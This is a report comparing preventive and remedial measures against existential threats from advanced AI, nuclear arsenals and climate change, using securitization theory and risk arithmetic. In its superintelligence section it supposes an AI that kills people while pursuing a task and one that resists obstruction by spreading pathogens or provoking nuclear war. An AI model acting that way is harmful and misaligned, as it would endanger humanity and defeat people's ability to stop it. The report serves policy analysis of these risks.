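# Preventive and remedial measures against existential threats: AI, nuclear weapons and climate

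## What counts as an existential danger

An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Nuclear arsenals, climate change and very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples, though people dispute all of them. Some people who want action on such threats call for preventive measures, such as a ban on a machine that nobody has built yet, to stop a danger from coming into existence. Others call for remedial measures, such as nuclear disarmament, to deal with a danger that already exists.

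Here, "danger" means a standing capacity for catastrophe, and "catastrophe" means the harm itself. A stockpile of warheads is therefore a danger even in a year when it causes no harm.

### Three states

With those two words we can describe three states of the world: no danger exists, a danger exists, or a catastrophe has happened. The atomic bomb makes the plainest example. Before 1945 nobody had a bomb. By the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had stockpiles. An all-out nuclear war would be the catastrophe, and it has not come. (The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was a catastrophe for two cities, but it did not threaten the species.)

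Preventive measures aim to stop states from building nuclear stockpiles. Governments might agree that no state will build the weapon, or keep tight control of uranium. Such measures cannot affect a stockpile that already exists, though they may still keep other countries from building their own. Existing stockpiles call for remedial measures, which either eliminate the danger or mitigate it. Dismantling every warhead would eliminate it. Mitigating measures leave the warheads in place but make war less likely, for example through a direct line between governments, or less deadly, for example through stores of food. Some measures do not fit neatly into one category, such as a ban on making further warheads, which prevents new ones but does not remove the old ones.

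The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that the danger arises, multiplied by the chance that it leads to catastrophe once it exists. Preventive measures lower the first number. For a stockpile that already exists, the first number is one, so only the second can be reduced, and it grows the longer the stockpile lasts. If the chance of all-out war were, purely for illustration, 1 per cent in every year that the stockpile lasts, the chance over a century would be about 63 per cent. A mitigating measure that halved the yearly chance would lower the total to about 39 per cent, while dismantling everything after ten years would keep it just under 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real yearly figure, and it surely varies, but both measures would lower the total whatever the figure is.

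Remedial measures usually follow the harm, as when a court awards damages or a crew cleans up an oil spill, but extinction would leave nobody to make repairs. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) notes that societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and reactor accidents by trial and error because they survived each one. He argues that waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage cannot work for an existential risk, so people have to foresee the threat and accept the burdens of acting early. A remedy for an existential threat must therefore come after the danger arises but before the catastrophe. Bostrom calls all such early action "preventive", whether it means dismantling a warhead or never building one. This report uses the word more narrowly, counting only the decision not to build as preventive and treating dismantling as remedial.

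### Two definitions

Bostrom's paper also supplied the definition that most later writers start from. He sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

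On Bostrom's view, a danger can count as existential even if people are unsure whether it could end humanity. He counts the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk created by humans, because some people at the time feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but people have to make decisions based on what they know at the time, and in 1945 they could not be sure.

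The second half of the definition, about lost potential, has drawn more criticism than the first. Bostrom's later work counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone stays alive. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that this puts a nuclear extinction in the same class as a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress. They think few people would accept this equivalence, and that it rests on one unusual moral outlook. Under Bostrom's wording, a permanent ban on advanced AI might itself qualify as an existential catastrophe if it permanently prevented technological maturity, but a halt, meaning an enforced stop for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions, would not.

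Even extinction is harder to define than it looks. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the end of life on Earth need not be an existential catastrophe if humans or their successors are living equally well on other planets.

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, sets a lower threshold. He defines "anthropogenic existential threats" as those that originate in human agency and could cause at least the collapse of civilisation and at most human extinction. Sears was a scholar of international relations whose work covered nuclear weapons, climate change and artificial general intelligence, among other threats, according to *Nathan Sears*, a tribute in Global Policy. His definition differs from Bostrom's in two ways that matter for the choice of measures. First, it covers only dangers that people create, and so could in principle choose not to create. This leaves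 out asteroids and other natural hazards, for which a state of "no danger" was never possible. Second, it includes a collapse that some people survive, which makes rebuilding conceivable, though hardly something to plan on.

Sears chose the word "threat" where Bostrom had written "risk". Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, explain that a threat is direct and looming, while a risk concerns more distant conditions that make harm possible. Calling something a threat invites emergency measures, a process scholars call securitization. Hobson and Corry also doubt that "humanity" is a single thing to protect, since some groups contribute far more to these dangers than others, and some are far more exposed to them.

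### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. Nobody has built it yet. The journalist Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that it has no precise definition but that developers seem to be getting close. Such an AI could be dangerous without malice. In Bostrom's example, a person asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives more down-to-earth examples in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. If people obstructed an AI's goals, he suggests, it could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or talk people into nuclear war. He adds that these fears do not concern current systems.

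The argument became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the chance at about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

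Surveys give lower figures. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high estimates raised the mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10 per cent. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but since the models learned from much the same human writing, their agreement probably adds little evidence.

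These figures measure different things. Hubinger's has a ten-year limit, Irving's has no time limit, and Williams's depends on what governments do. The survey question is close to Bostrom's definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an estimate of 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His estimate is for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which is closer to Sears's definition.

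Some doubters reject the numbers altogether. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Prothom Alo, that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, similarly argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, and she thinks predictions of doom are not. This is a fair objection to the precision of "10 per cent", but it does less to show that the true chance is small, and on Bostrom's account ignorance is itself part of the risk.

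Other doubters think that killing everyone is very hard. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a pathogen requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar view. Mediafax's *Cât de real este riscul ca inteligența artificială să distrugă omenirea?* reports that a RAND analysis found extinction through nuclear weapons infeasible in the scenarios it covered, but could not rule out extinction through biotechnology or deliberate changes to the atmosphere. An AI would also need a large capacity to act in the physical world, and people might notice and stop it.

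That last point matters most for the choice of measures. Remedial measures might be enough if people could detect a hostile superintelligence and shut it down. Otherwise, the only safe time to act would be before anyone built it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander disagree about the danger from AI, and therefore about the remedy. Pinker holds that intelligence is not a single quantity of power, that any mind is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his own argument needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, and that at some point one will surpass humans. This seems right, though the need for experiments could still slow such a system down. Pinker takes bioterrorism,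 cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent and wants an international agreement to slow development as well as better safety research. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report, sets out both positions.

### Nuclear arsenals

Nuclear arsenals are the clearest case of a danger that already exists. The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023, nearly nine-tenths of them American or Russian. The blasts alone would not kill everyone. The larger fear is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and causes harvests to fail. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United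 States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Reisner and colleagues, who modelled the fires differently, expect much less soot and milder effects.

Even the higher estimate leaves some 3 billion people alive, so whether nuclear war counts as an existential danger depends on the definition. Bostrom says that a war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk. He includes an all-out war, partly because nobody can be sure that the species would survive it and partly because the survivors might never rebuild. RAND's finding that nuclear extinction was infeasible weakens the first reason but does not address the second. Nuclear war meets Sears's standard more easily, since a war that starved billions could very plausibly bring down civilisation. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (2025) takes this view, and treats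 the risk of nuclear war as reason enough to reorder relations among the great powers.

### Greenhouse warming

Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, where it traps heat. Much of the gas stays there for centuries, so the danger consists of what people have already emitted, and it grows with every year of further emissions. Some of the harm has also begun, in heatwaves and droughts, which means that danger and harm overlap here in a way that they do not with warheads. (Climate policy uses "mitigation" to mean cutting emissions, which is a different sense from the mitigating measures described above.)

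Of the three threats, climate change is the one that writers on extinction most often omit or rank near the bottom. Bostrom classes moderate warming as endurable. He includes runaway warming as a possible route to extinction, but places it eleventh in a list ordered roughly by probability, with nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low. Kemp and colleagues, however, argued in 2022 that researchers have hardly explored the worst cases, and that warming could make other threats worse.

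The physical evidence is consistent with both views. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, expects a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C. But in a model by Schneider and colleagues, low clouds broke up once carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, and this added another 8 °C. The modellers stress the uncertainty of this result. If it is wrong and no similar effect is found, people could survive and partly repair much of the damage from warming. The rule that every remedy must come before the harm would then apply less strictly to climate than to AI and nuclear weapons.

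## How calls for security describe threats and measures

A remedy for an existential threat has to come before the catastrophe, so its advocates must persuade governments to act on something that has not happened. Securitization theory describes how such persuasion works. The theory is relevant to choosing measures because how a speaker describes a danger affects which responses seem reasonable.

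### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their book *Security* (1998). They treat securitization as something people do by speaking, much as a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition from Buzan and Wæver, in which a political community comes to treat something as an existential threat, which allows for "urgent and exceptional measures".

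A call for security starts with a speaker, usually someone with authority, such as a president or a famous scientist. The speaker names something that has to survive, most often a state, though it can be a religion or a species. The speaker then describes a threat to its existence and a point of no return, after which action will come too late. The story also includes a way out, which is the measure the speaker wants. This is usually a measure that people would reject in ordinary times, such as mass surveillance or a ban on a whole line of research. The audience may accept the story or refuse it. If nobody believes the speaker, the attempt to securitize the issue has failed.

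Arguments for preventive and remedial measures differ in where they place the point of no return and in how their advocates have to justify urgency. A campaigner against superintelligence and a campaigner for nuclear disarmament may both speak for humanity and warn of extinction. For the campaigner against superintelligence, the point of no return is the moment someone builds it, so the campaigner has to explain why something that does not exist is urgent. The disarmament campaigner places that point at the launch of the missiles and has to explain why the deadline is near after some eighty years without a nuclear war.

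The theory does not settle whether a threat is real, since an audience can accept a false alarm or ignore a real threat. Acceptance also doesn't guarantee that the measure will work. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* gives the war on terror as an example. The United States persuaded allies and even some enemies to join it, but the wars it then fought in Afghanistan and Iraq exposed the limits of American power. Wæver compares securitization to raising a bet, because the speaker also stands to lose something. He generally prefers to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can still bargain over them.

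Similar descriptions of a threat can also lead to quite different policies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) describes how officials in the United States, the European Union and China talk about AI as a threat in similar terms but govern it differently. Securitization theory explains how AI became a security issue, but explains much less about what each bureaucracy then did with it.

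### Speaking for humanity

Some speakers want to protect something larger than a state. Buzan and Wæver called this macrosecuritization in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). They had long argued that states and similar groups would dominate security politics, because such groups easily come to see one another as threats, while a person who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. But some appeals had reached beyond such groups, and Vuori lists their examples as the Cold War, the movement against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror.

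Vuori notes two differences between appeals on behalf of humanity and appeals to national security. Most states have laws that give officials extra powers in a national emergency, but nobody automatically gains powers when an international body declares a climate emergency. It also tends to be less clear who is making an appeal on behalf of humanity, whereas a minister who invokes national security openly speaks for one country.

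Sears's doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), examines why these appeals so often fail. It defines failure as a case where someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of an existential threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do not do enough to reduce the danger. No world government exists to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders face two competing accounts: that a technology threatens everyone and states should restrain themselves together, or that a rival threatens the nation and the technology is part of the defence. The appeal fails if leaders fear the rival more than the technology.

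Sears argues that three variables determine which story prevails: how stable the distribution of power among states is, the power and interests of the domestic groups that try to win over the state, and what political leaders themselves believe about the threat. He applied them to the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014.

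The atomic talks failed while the biological ones produced a treaty, which fits the theory reasonably well. The postwar order was still taking shape in 1946, whereas relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had grown calmer by 1972. The AI case was still unfolding when Sears finished writing, shortly before his death in March 2023.

Sears's definition of failure already includes an inadequate response, so his explanation that the great powers did not agree comes close to restating what it is supposed to explain. He also relies on only three cases, and the biological weapons case partly counts against his theory. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that the United States gave up its biological weapons for national security reasons, to make its adversaries less likely to acquire them. The convention came later, and it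 achieved less than its text promised because the Soviet Union signed it and secretly kept its own programme going. On this reading of the US decision, national fears can sometimes be a first step towards protecting everyone.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see similar opportunities in AI. A government that makes companies guard their models against Chinese theft also keeps those models away from terrorists. But both writers expect national fears to do harm where states care most about beating a rival to a decisive technology. In the extreme case, a state might bomb another's data centres to stop it from gaining a lead that nobody could overcome.

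Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer a different explanation, based on ideas about time. They studied the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, and concluded that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or treat them as permanent. A threat seen as permanent has no obvious point of no return, which makes the case for exceptional measures much weaker. Rendall, who builds on Sears in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, adds that when nuclear weapons were new, people did not even agree that they were an existential threat.

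### Threat talk and risk talk

Securitization theorists originally had one model of security talk, built around threats. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that talk of risk follows a different logic and should have its own name, riskification, and tested the idea on climate change. Hobson and Corry later applied this distinction to existential threats. Threat talk is about a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy missile, while risk talk is about background conditions, such as a coastal city's lack of a sea wall.

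A threat calls for defence and may justify secrecy or the suspension of normal rules, while a risk calls for precaution over many years, through monitoring, safety margins and greater resilience. In ordinary politics, people trade one good against another. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take this three-way comparison from Rhinard and colleagues, who used it to study how countries adapt to climate change.

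Corry's distinction between threats and risks can seem to match the one between remedial and preventive measures. An existing arsenal looks like a threat that needs a remedy, while a machine that nobody has built looks like a risk that needs precaution, which sounds much like prevention.

Supporters of both preventive and remedial measures use the language of threat as well as the language of risk. A ban on superintelligence is preventive, but many of its supporters argue for it in the language of threat. They say that the machine could kill everyone, that someone may build it soon, and that only an exceptional measure will do. Controls on uranium are also preventive, but they deal with the conditions that make a bomb possible, which fits the language of risk. Stores of food for use after a nuclear war are remedial, and the argument for them is about resilience, which also belongs to the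 language of risk. A campaigner who wants every warhead dismantled because a war could start tomorrow is asking for a remedy in the language of threat.

Corry's distinction concerns how directly something would cause harm, whereas the preventive–remedial distinction concerns whether the danger exists yet, so the two do not always coincide. Carbon dioxide is already in the air but causes harm indirectly, while a hostile superintelligence does not exist but would cause harm directly if the warnings are right.

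This creates a difficulty for people who want to ban a technology that does not exist yet. They can describe it as a risk, but that usually leads to regulation rather than prohibition. Describing it as a threat can support a prohibition, but they then have to make the technology feel close. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw the line between ordinary politics and securitization in roughly the same place. They think that requiring AI developers to report how they train and test large models fits within ordinary politics, as similar rules do for medicines and aircraft. A system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

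### Twenty-five American texts about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also studied how people in the United States talk about AI and security. They marked passages in 25 "speech acts" (official documents, expert statements and press articles) with 30 codes for themes such as regulation or militarization. They started with codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

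"Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "control" 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. Risk was about three times as common as threat, but this does not show that Americans mostly engage in risk talk in Corry's sense. The code for risk also appeared often in texts about adversaries and military competition, so a word's context matters more than the word itself.

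The clearest contrast is between two government documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation made up about 20 per cent of codings and militarization less than 2 per cent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, regulation made up about 3 per cent and militarization nearly 11. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. They read the order as risk talk and the report as threat talk, and attribute the difference mainly to the institutions' roles. Two of the 25 texts, one of them a speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, had no security language of either kind.

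Most of the scientists and experts spoke for humanity, though they too varied in how they described the danger. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat talk, even though its key word is "risk". They class the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as risk talk because these warn of catastrophe but call for research and international governance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm, was an exception. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wanted to protect the "free world" and presented China as the main threat.

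The sample is small and entirely American, and its press articles come mainly from CNN and The New York Times. It ends in 2024, before the big public campaign for a ban on superintelligence. The raw counts give more weight to long documents. Most of the threat talk came from the first Trump administration and most of the risk talk from Biden's, so party could explain part of the apparent effect of institutions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells raise this possibility and call the evidence inconclusive.

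They conclude that governments should favour risk management because it makes lasting cooperation easier. This is plausible, but the counts do not establish it, since they measure how people talk and not what happened afterwards. Describing threats as risks can also make insecurity seem permanent and surveillance seem normal, as they acknowledge.

### The verbs in three texts

People describe measures as imprecisely as they describe dangers. Three short texts, one each on AI, nuclear weapons and climate, show this.

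The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release for the statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, criticises companies for pursuing the technology without broad public consent.

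Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, promise never to "develop, test, produce, manufacture, otherwise acquire, possess or stockpile" such weapons. A member that has them must "destroy them as soon as possible". Article 2 of the 1992 United Nations climate convention sets the aim of "stabilization of greenhouse gas concentrations" at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system".

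Whether a measure is preventive or remedial depends on whether its target already exists, and the words "prevent" and "prohibition" are not reliable signs of this. Of these passages, only the climate one contains the word "prevent", and it deals with a danger that already existed in 1992. It aims to prevent a dangerous level of interference with the climate through stabilization, which stops the stock of gas from growing but leaves the existing gas in place. "Prohibition" appears in both the AI statement and the name of the nuclear treaty. Nobody can destroy a superintelligence that does not exist, and a promise not to develop a bomb does not remove one that has already been built. The nuclear treaty needs both preventive and remedial verbs because some states have the weapon and most do not.

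The texts also differ in how final they are. The nuclear promise holds "under any circumstances", while the AI prohibition can end if certain conditions are met. The climate text allows time for ecosystems to adapt and for economic development to continue, and weighing goods against each other like this belongs to ordinary politics.

None of the passages just quoted mentions extinction. The superintelligence statement mentions it in a paragraph of context, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security, so that paragraph mixes threats to humanity with threats to states. The nuclear treaty grew out of a campaign about the humanitarian effects of the weapons, and Vuori thinks this more modest argument worked better than warnings about the end of civilisation. It did work better for getting a treaty, but it may not have removed any warheads.

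### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry worry about how governments might use the idea of existential security. Sears had assumed that the logic of security stays the same whether one protects a state or the species. Hobson and Corry doubt this because that logic developed around sovereign states, with their enemies, secrets and emergency powers. Applying it to the whole planet may reproduce those habits, and perhaps bring in the idea of a world state.

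Hobson and Corry expect the already powerful to decide what counts as a threat to humanity and what to do about it. A "global security elite" could then pursue its own interests in everyone's name. They note that states have justified wars and interventions as protecting human life. They also warn against treating broad risks as urgently as threats, since there is almost no limit to the conditions that might one day make a catastrophe possible. Their example is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", in which he considered worldwide surveillance to stop individuals from using a destructive technology.

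Defenders of existential security reply that the measures they want often restrain the powerful more than anyone else. Nuclear disarmament would take weapons from the few states that have them, and a ban on superintelligence would bind the richest companies first. *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, a chapter on the ethics of securitization, supplies another reply by setting conditions that any emergency measure should meet. It holds that governments may securitize an issue if they can reasonably expect this to be the best option, but have a duty to do so only after less harmful alternatives have failed. The test for a duty is hard to apply to an existential threat, because a failed alternative might leave nobody alive to try another, but the test for permission would still rule out many abuses.

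Defenders can also make their case without proposing a world authority. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* appeals to states' own interests, arguing that a nuclear catastrophe would defeat the central purpose of national security, which is survival. It recommends better relations among the great powers and "common security". This approach answers the fear of a world state better than the fear of domination by a few states, because the great powers would still make the decisions.

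The objection is more serious for some measures than for others. A state that dismantles its own warheads gains no power over anyone. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors and penalties, and someone would have to control them. Someone would also have to decide when to lift the ban, and the Future of Life Institute's statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or whether the public has been persuaded.

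## Telling preventive measures from remedial ones

A measure is preventive if people take it before the danger exists, and remedial if the danger already exists. A remedial measure is eliminating if it would remove all of the danger by working fully, and mitigating if some danger would remain even then.

These definitions depend on what a measure would do if people carried it out, so a ban on building a weapon is still preventive even if somebody breaks it. A treaty that cuts arsenals by nine-tenths is mitigating because a tenth of the warheads would remain even if every state complied, though the treaty may also be a step towards eliminating them. The method doesn't matter either, since governments can pursue a preventive aim through a treaty, an export licence or a bombing raid.

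### Older ways of sorting measures

Researchers who study accidents and disease have sorted protective measures in similar ways since at least the 1950s. William Haddon, an American physician who led the federal agency for road safety, drew up a list of ten strategies. He first applied it to injuries from energy, such as burns and car crash injuries, and by 1980 he had extended it to all kinds of hazards, including weapons. The list in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* begins with "To prevent the creation of the hazard in the first place", and one of Haddon's examples is not producing plutonium.

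The other nine roughly follow the path from hazard to harm. People can create less of the hazard, for example by mining less asbestos. They can keep it from escaping, as when they impound nuclear waste, or control how fast it escapes, as control rods do in a reactor. They can move people away from the hazard, put up a barrier, change the hazard, or make people more resistant through immunisation. Once harm has begun, they can limit the damage and then repair it.

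None of Haddon's ten strategies clearly covers destroying a hazard that already exists. He held that his list included every possible measure, so dismantling a warhead would have to count as preventing the hazard's release or changing its basic qualities. Guarding a warhead and dismantling one could then fall under the same strategy, although most of the argument about nuclear disarmament is over which of the two to do.

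Haddon also pointed out that people can often reduce harm without knowing its exact cause. Pasteurising milk works even if nobody knows which microbes were in it. This is true of many remedial measures, but much less true of avoiding the creation of a hazard, because people have to know what not to make.

Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, think the great merit of Haddon's first strategy is that it makes people ask whether a hazard has to exist at all. They suggest applying it to cigarettes, some handguns and toys with lead paint. Halting manufacture would prevent new ones from being made, but it wouldn't remove those already in people's homes when Runyan and Baker wrote. Even this strategy is therefore only partly preventive once the product is on sale.

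Public health has its own scale of prevention, which Leavell and Clark introduced in 1958. *The potential for genomics to help guide preventive strategies in psychiatry* gives an example of each level. Primary prevention stops a disease from starting, as vaccines do. Secondary prevention catches it early, as a Pap smear does for cervical cancer. Tertiary prevention limits the disability that follows, for example through occupational therapy after a stroke.

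All three levels concern the disease, which corresponds to the catastrophe. The danger corresponds to a risk factor such as smoking, and some authors have added a level for it. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* defines "primordial" prevention as stopping the risk factor from developing, for instance by getting fewer teenagers to take up smoking. Doctors count helping a smoker to quit as primary prevention. In this report's terms, only the work with teenagers who have never smoked is preventive. Helping a smoker to quit is an eliminating measure, because it removes a danger that already exists.

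Authors also use the labels differently. *Compression of Morbidity* classes avoiding a second heart attack as secondary prevention, while the psychiatric article classes avoiding relapses as tertiary. *Climate Change Adaptation Methods for Public Health Prevention in Australia* describes primordial prevention as changing the broad conditions that raise the risk of disease, which is a larger task than keeping teenagers from smoking.

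*Disaster risk management*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), has the closest match to the preventive–remedial split. It separates "prospective" work, which avoids new risks, from "corrective" work, which removes or reduces existing ones. Better planning of where to build is prospective, and strengthening an old bridge is corrective. A third category, "compensatory" work, covers risks that people cannot effectively reduce, through measures such as insurance and emergency funds.

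Its corrective work also includes moving people out of harm's way. Moving a village off a flood plain removes the risk to the villagers, even though the river still floods. For most disasters this is as good as removing the hazard, but relocation helps little against a threat to all of humanity because people have nowhere else to go.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg designed the scheme in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) specifically for such threats. It has three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely, response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Resilience can come from people who live in isolated places or have several years of stored food. The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between layers are not crisp.

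Their "prevention" means stopping a catastrophe from starting, so it covers dismantling warheads as well as never building them. Their advice on accidents is just as broad, grouping failsafe systems and safer operating routines with giving up an accident-prone technology altogether. This grouping makes sense for their purpose, since all of these measures lower the same probability. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to build the technology, who mainly has to choose between doing without it and running it safely.

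The table below applies the definitions to five nuclear measures. The placements are inferences from each scheme's definitions, and some are debatable.

| Measure | Kind of measure | Haddon's strategy | Level in public health | Layer in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state ever builds the bomb | Preventive | Do not create the hazard | Primordial | Prevention |
| States dismantle every warhead | Remedial, eliminating | No clear place | Primary | Prevention |
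| Governments set up a direct line for use in a crisis | Remedial, mitigating | Prevent release | Primary | Prevention |
| Governments plan how to stop a war after the first strikes | Remedial, mitigating | Limit the release | Secondary | Response |
| Countries store food for a nuclear winter | Remedial, mitigating | Make people more resistant | Tertiary | Resilience |

### A chain of three probabilities

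The chance that a danger ends in extinction is the product of three probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(danger arises) × P(release or use, given that it exists) × P(everyone dies, given release or use)

Suppose, for illustration, that a danger has a 0.5 chance of arising. If it arises, there is a 0.2 chance that someone uses it or that it escapes, and if that happens, there is a 0.1 chance that everyone dies. The chance of extinction is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. A preventive measure that halved the chance of the danger arising, to 0.25, would reduce the chance of extinction to 0.005. Halving either the chance of use or escape, to 0.1, or the chance that everyone then dies, to 0.05, would have the same effect.

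Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude from this that people should compare proportional reductions, because subtracting the same amount from different probabilities changes the total risk by different amounts. In the example, taking 0.05 off the chance that the danger arises lowers the total by only 0.001, compared with 0.0025 for the chance of use and 0.005 for the chance that use kills everyone. They also warn that a probability close to 1 may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid struck the Earth, the catastrophe would almost certainly be global, so they would rather work on deflecting the asteroid and on securing food.

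Their own formula also has three factors, but it divides the path to extinction at different points. The first factor is the probability that a catastrophe happens, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A ban that halves the chance of a weapon being built lowers this to 0.05, and so does a safety device that halves the chance of its use, so the 0.05 alone is not enough to tell which measure was taken. The other two factors are the chance that the catastrophe becomes global and the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Their product is the 0.1 at the end of the chain above.

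Once the danger exists, its chance of arising is 1, and only remedial measures can lower the total probability. In the example, the total doubles to 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 before anyone has used the weapon.

If the owners dismantle the weapon, the only remaining risk is that someone builds it again. The chance that the danger arises is then the chance of rebuilding, so a measure that eliminates the danger needs to be followed by a preventive one that stops it from returning.

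The chain is a simplification, because a single measure can lower one probability and raise another. A ban that drove research into secret laboratories might make a dangerous system less likely to appear but more likely to escape if it did. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out such interactions. The result also depends on what counts as the final harm. Sears's definition includes the collapse of civilisation, which would raise the last probability and therefore the total.

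### Precaution, pre-emption and deterrence

Precaution, which people often treat as a synonym for prevention, concerns how much evidence people need before they act. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay preventive action. It treated a precautionary approach as part of the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court applied that duty both where no harm has happened yet and where some has happened and more may follow.

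Precaution can therefore support both preventive and mitigating measures. Halting AI development on uncertain evidence would be precautionary and preventive. Taking missiles off high alert, in case nuclear winter would be as severe as the more pessimistic models predict, would be precautionary and mitigating. A preventive measure need not be precautionary. The case for controlling uranium after 1945, for example, did not depend on uncertain science, because nobody doubted that an atomic bomb would work.

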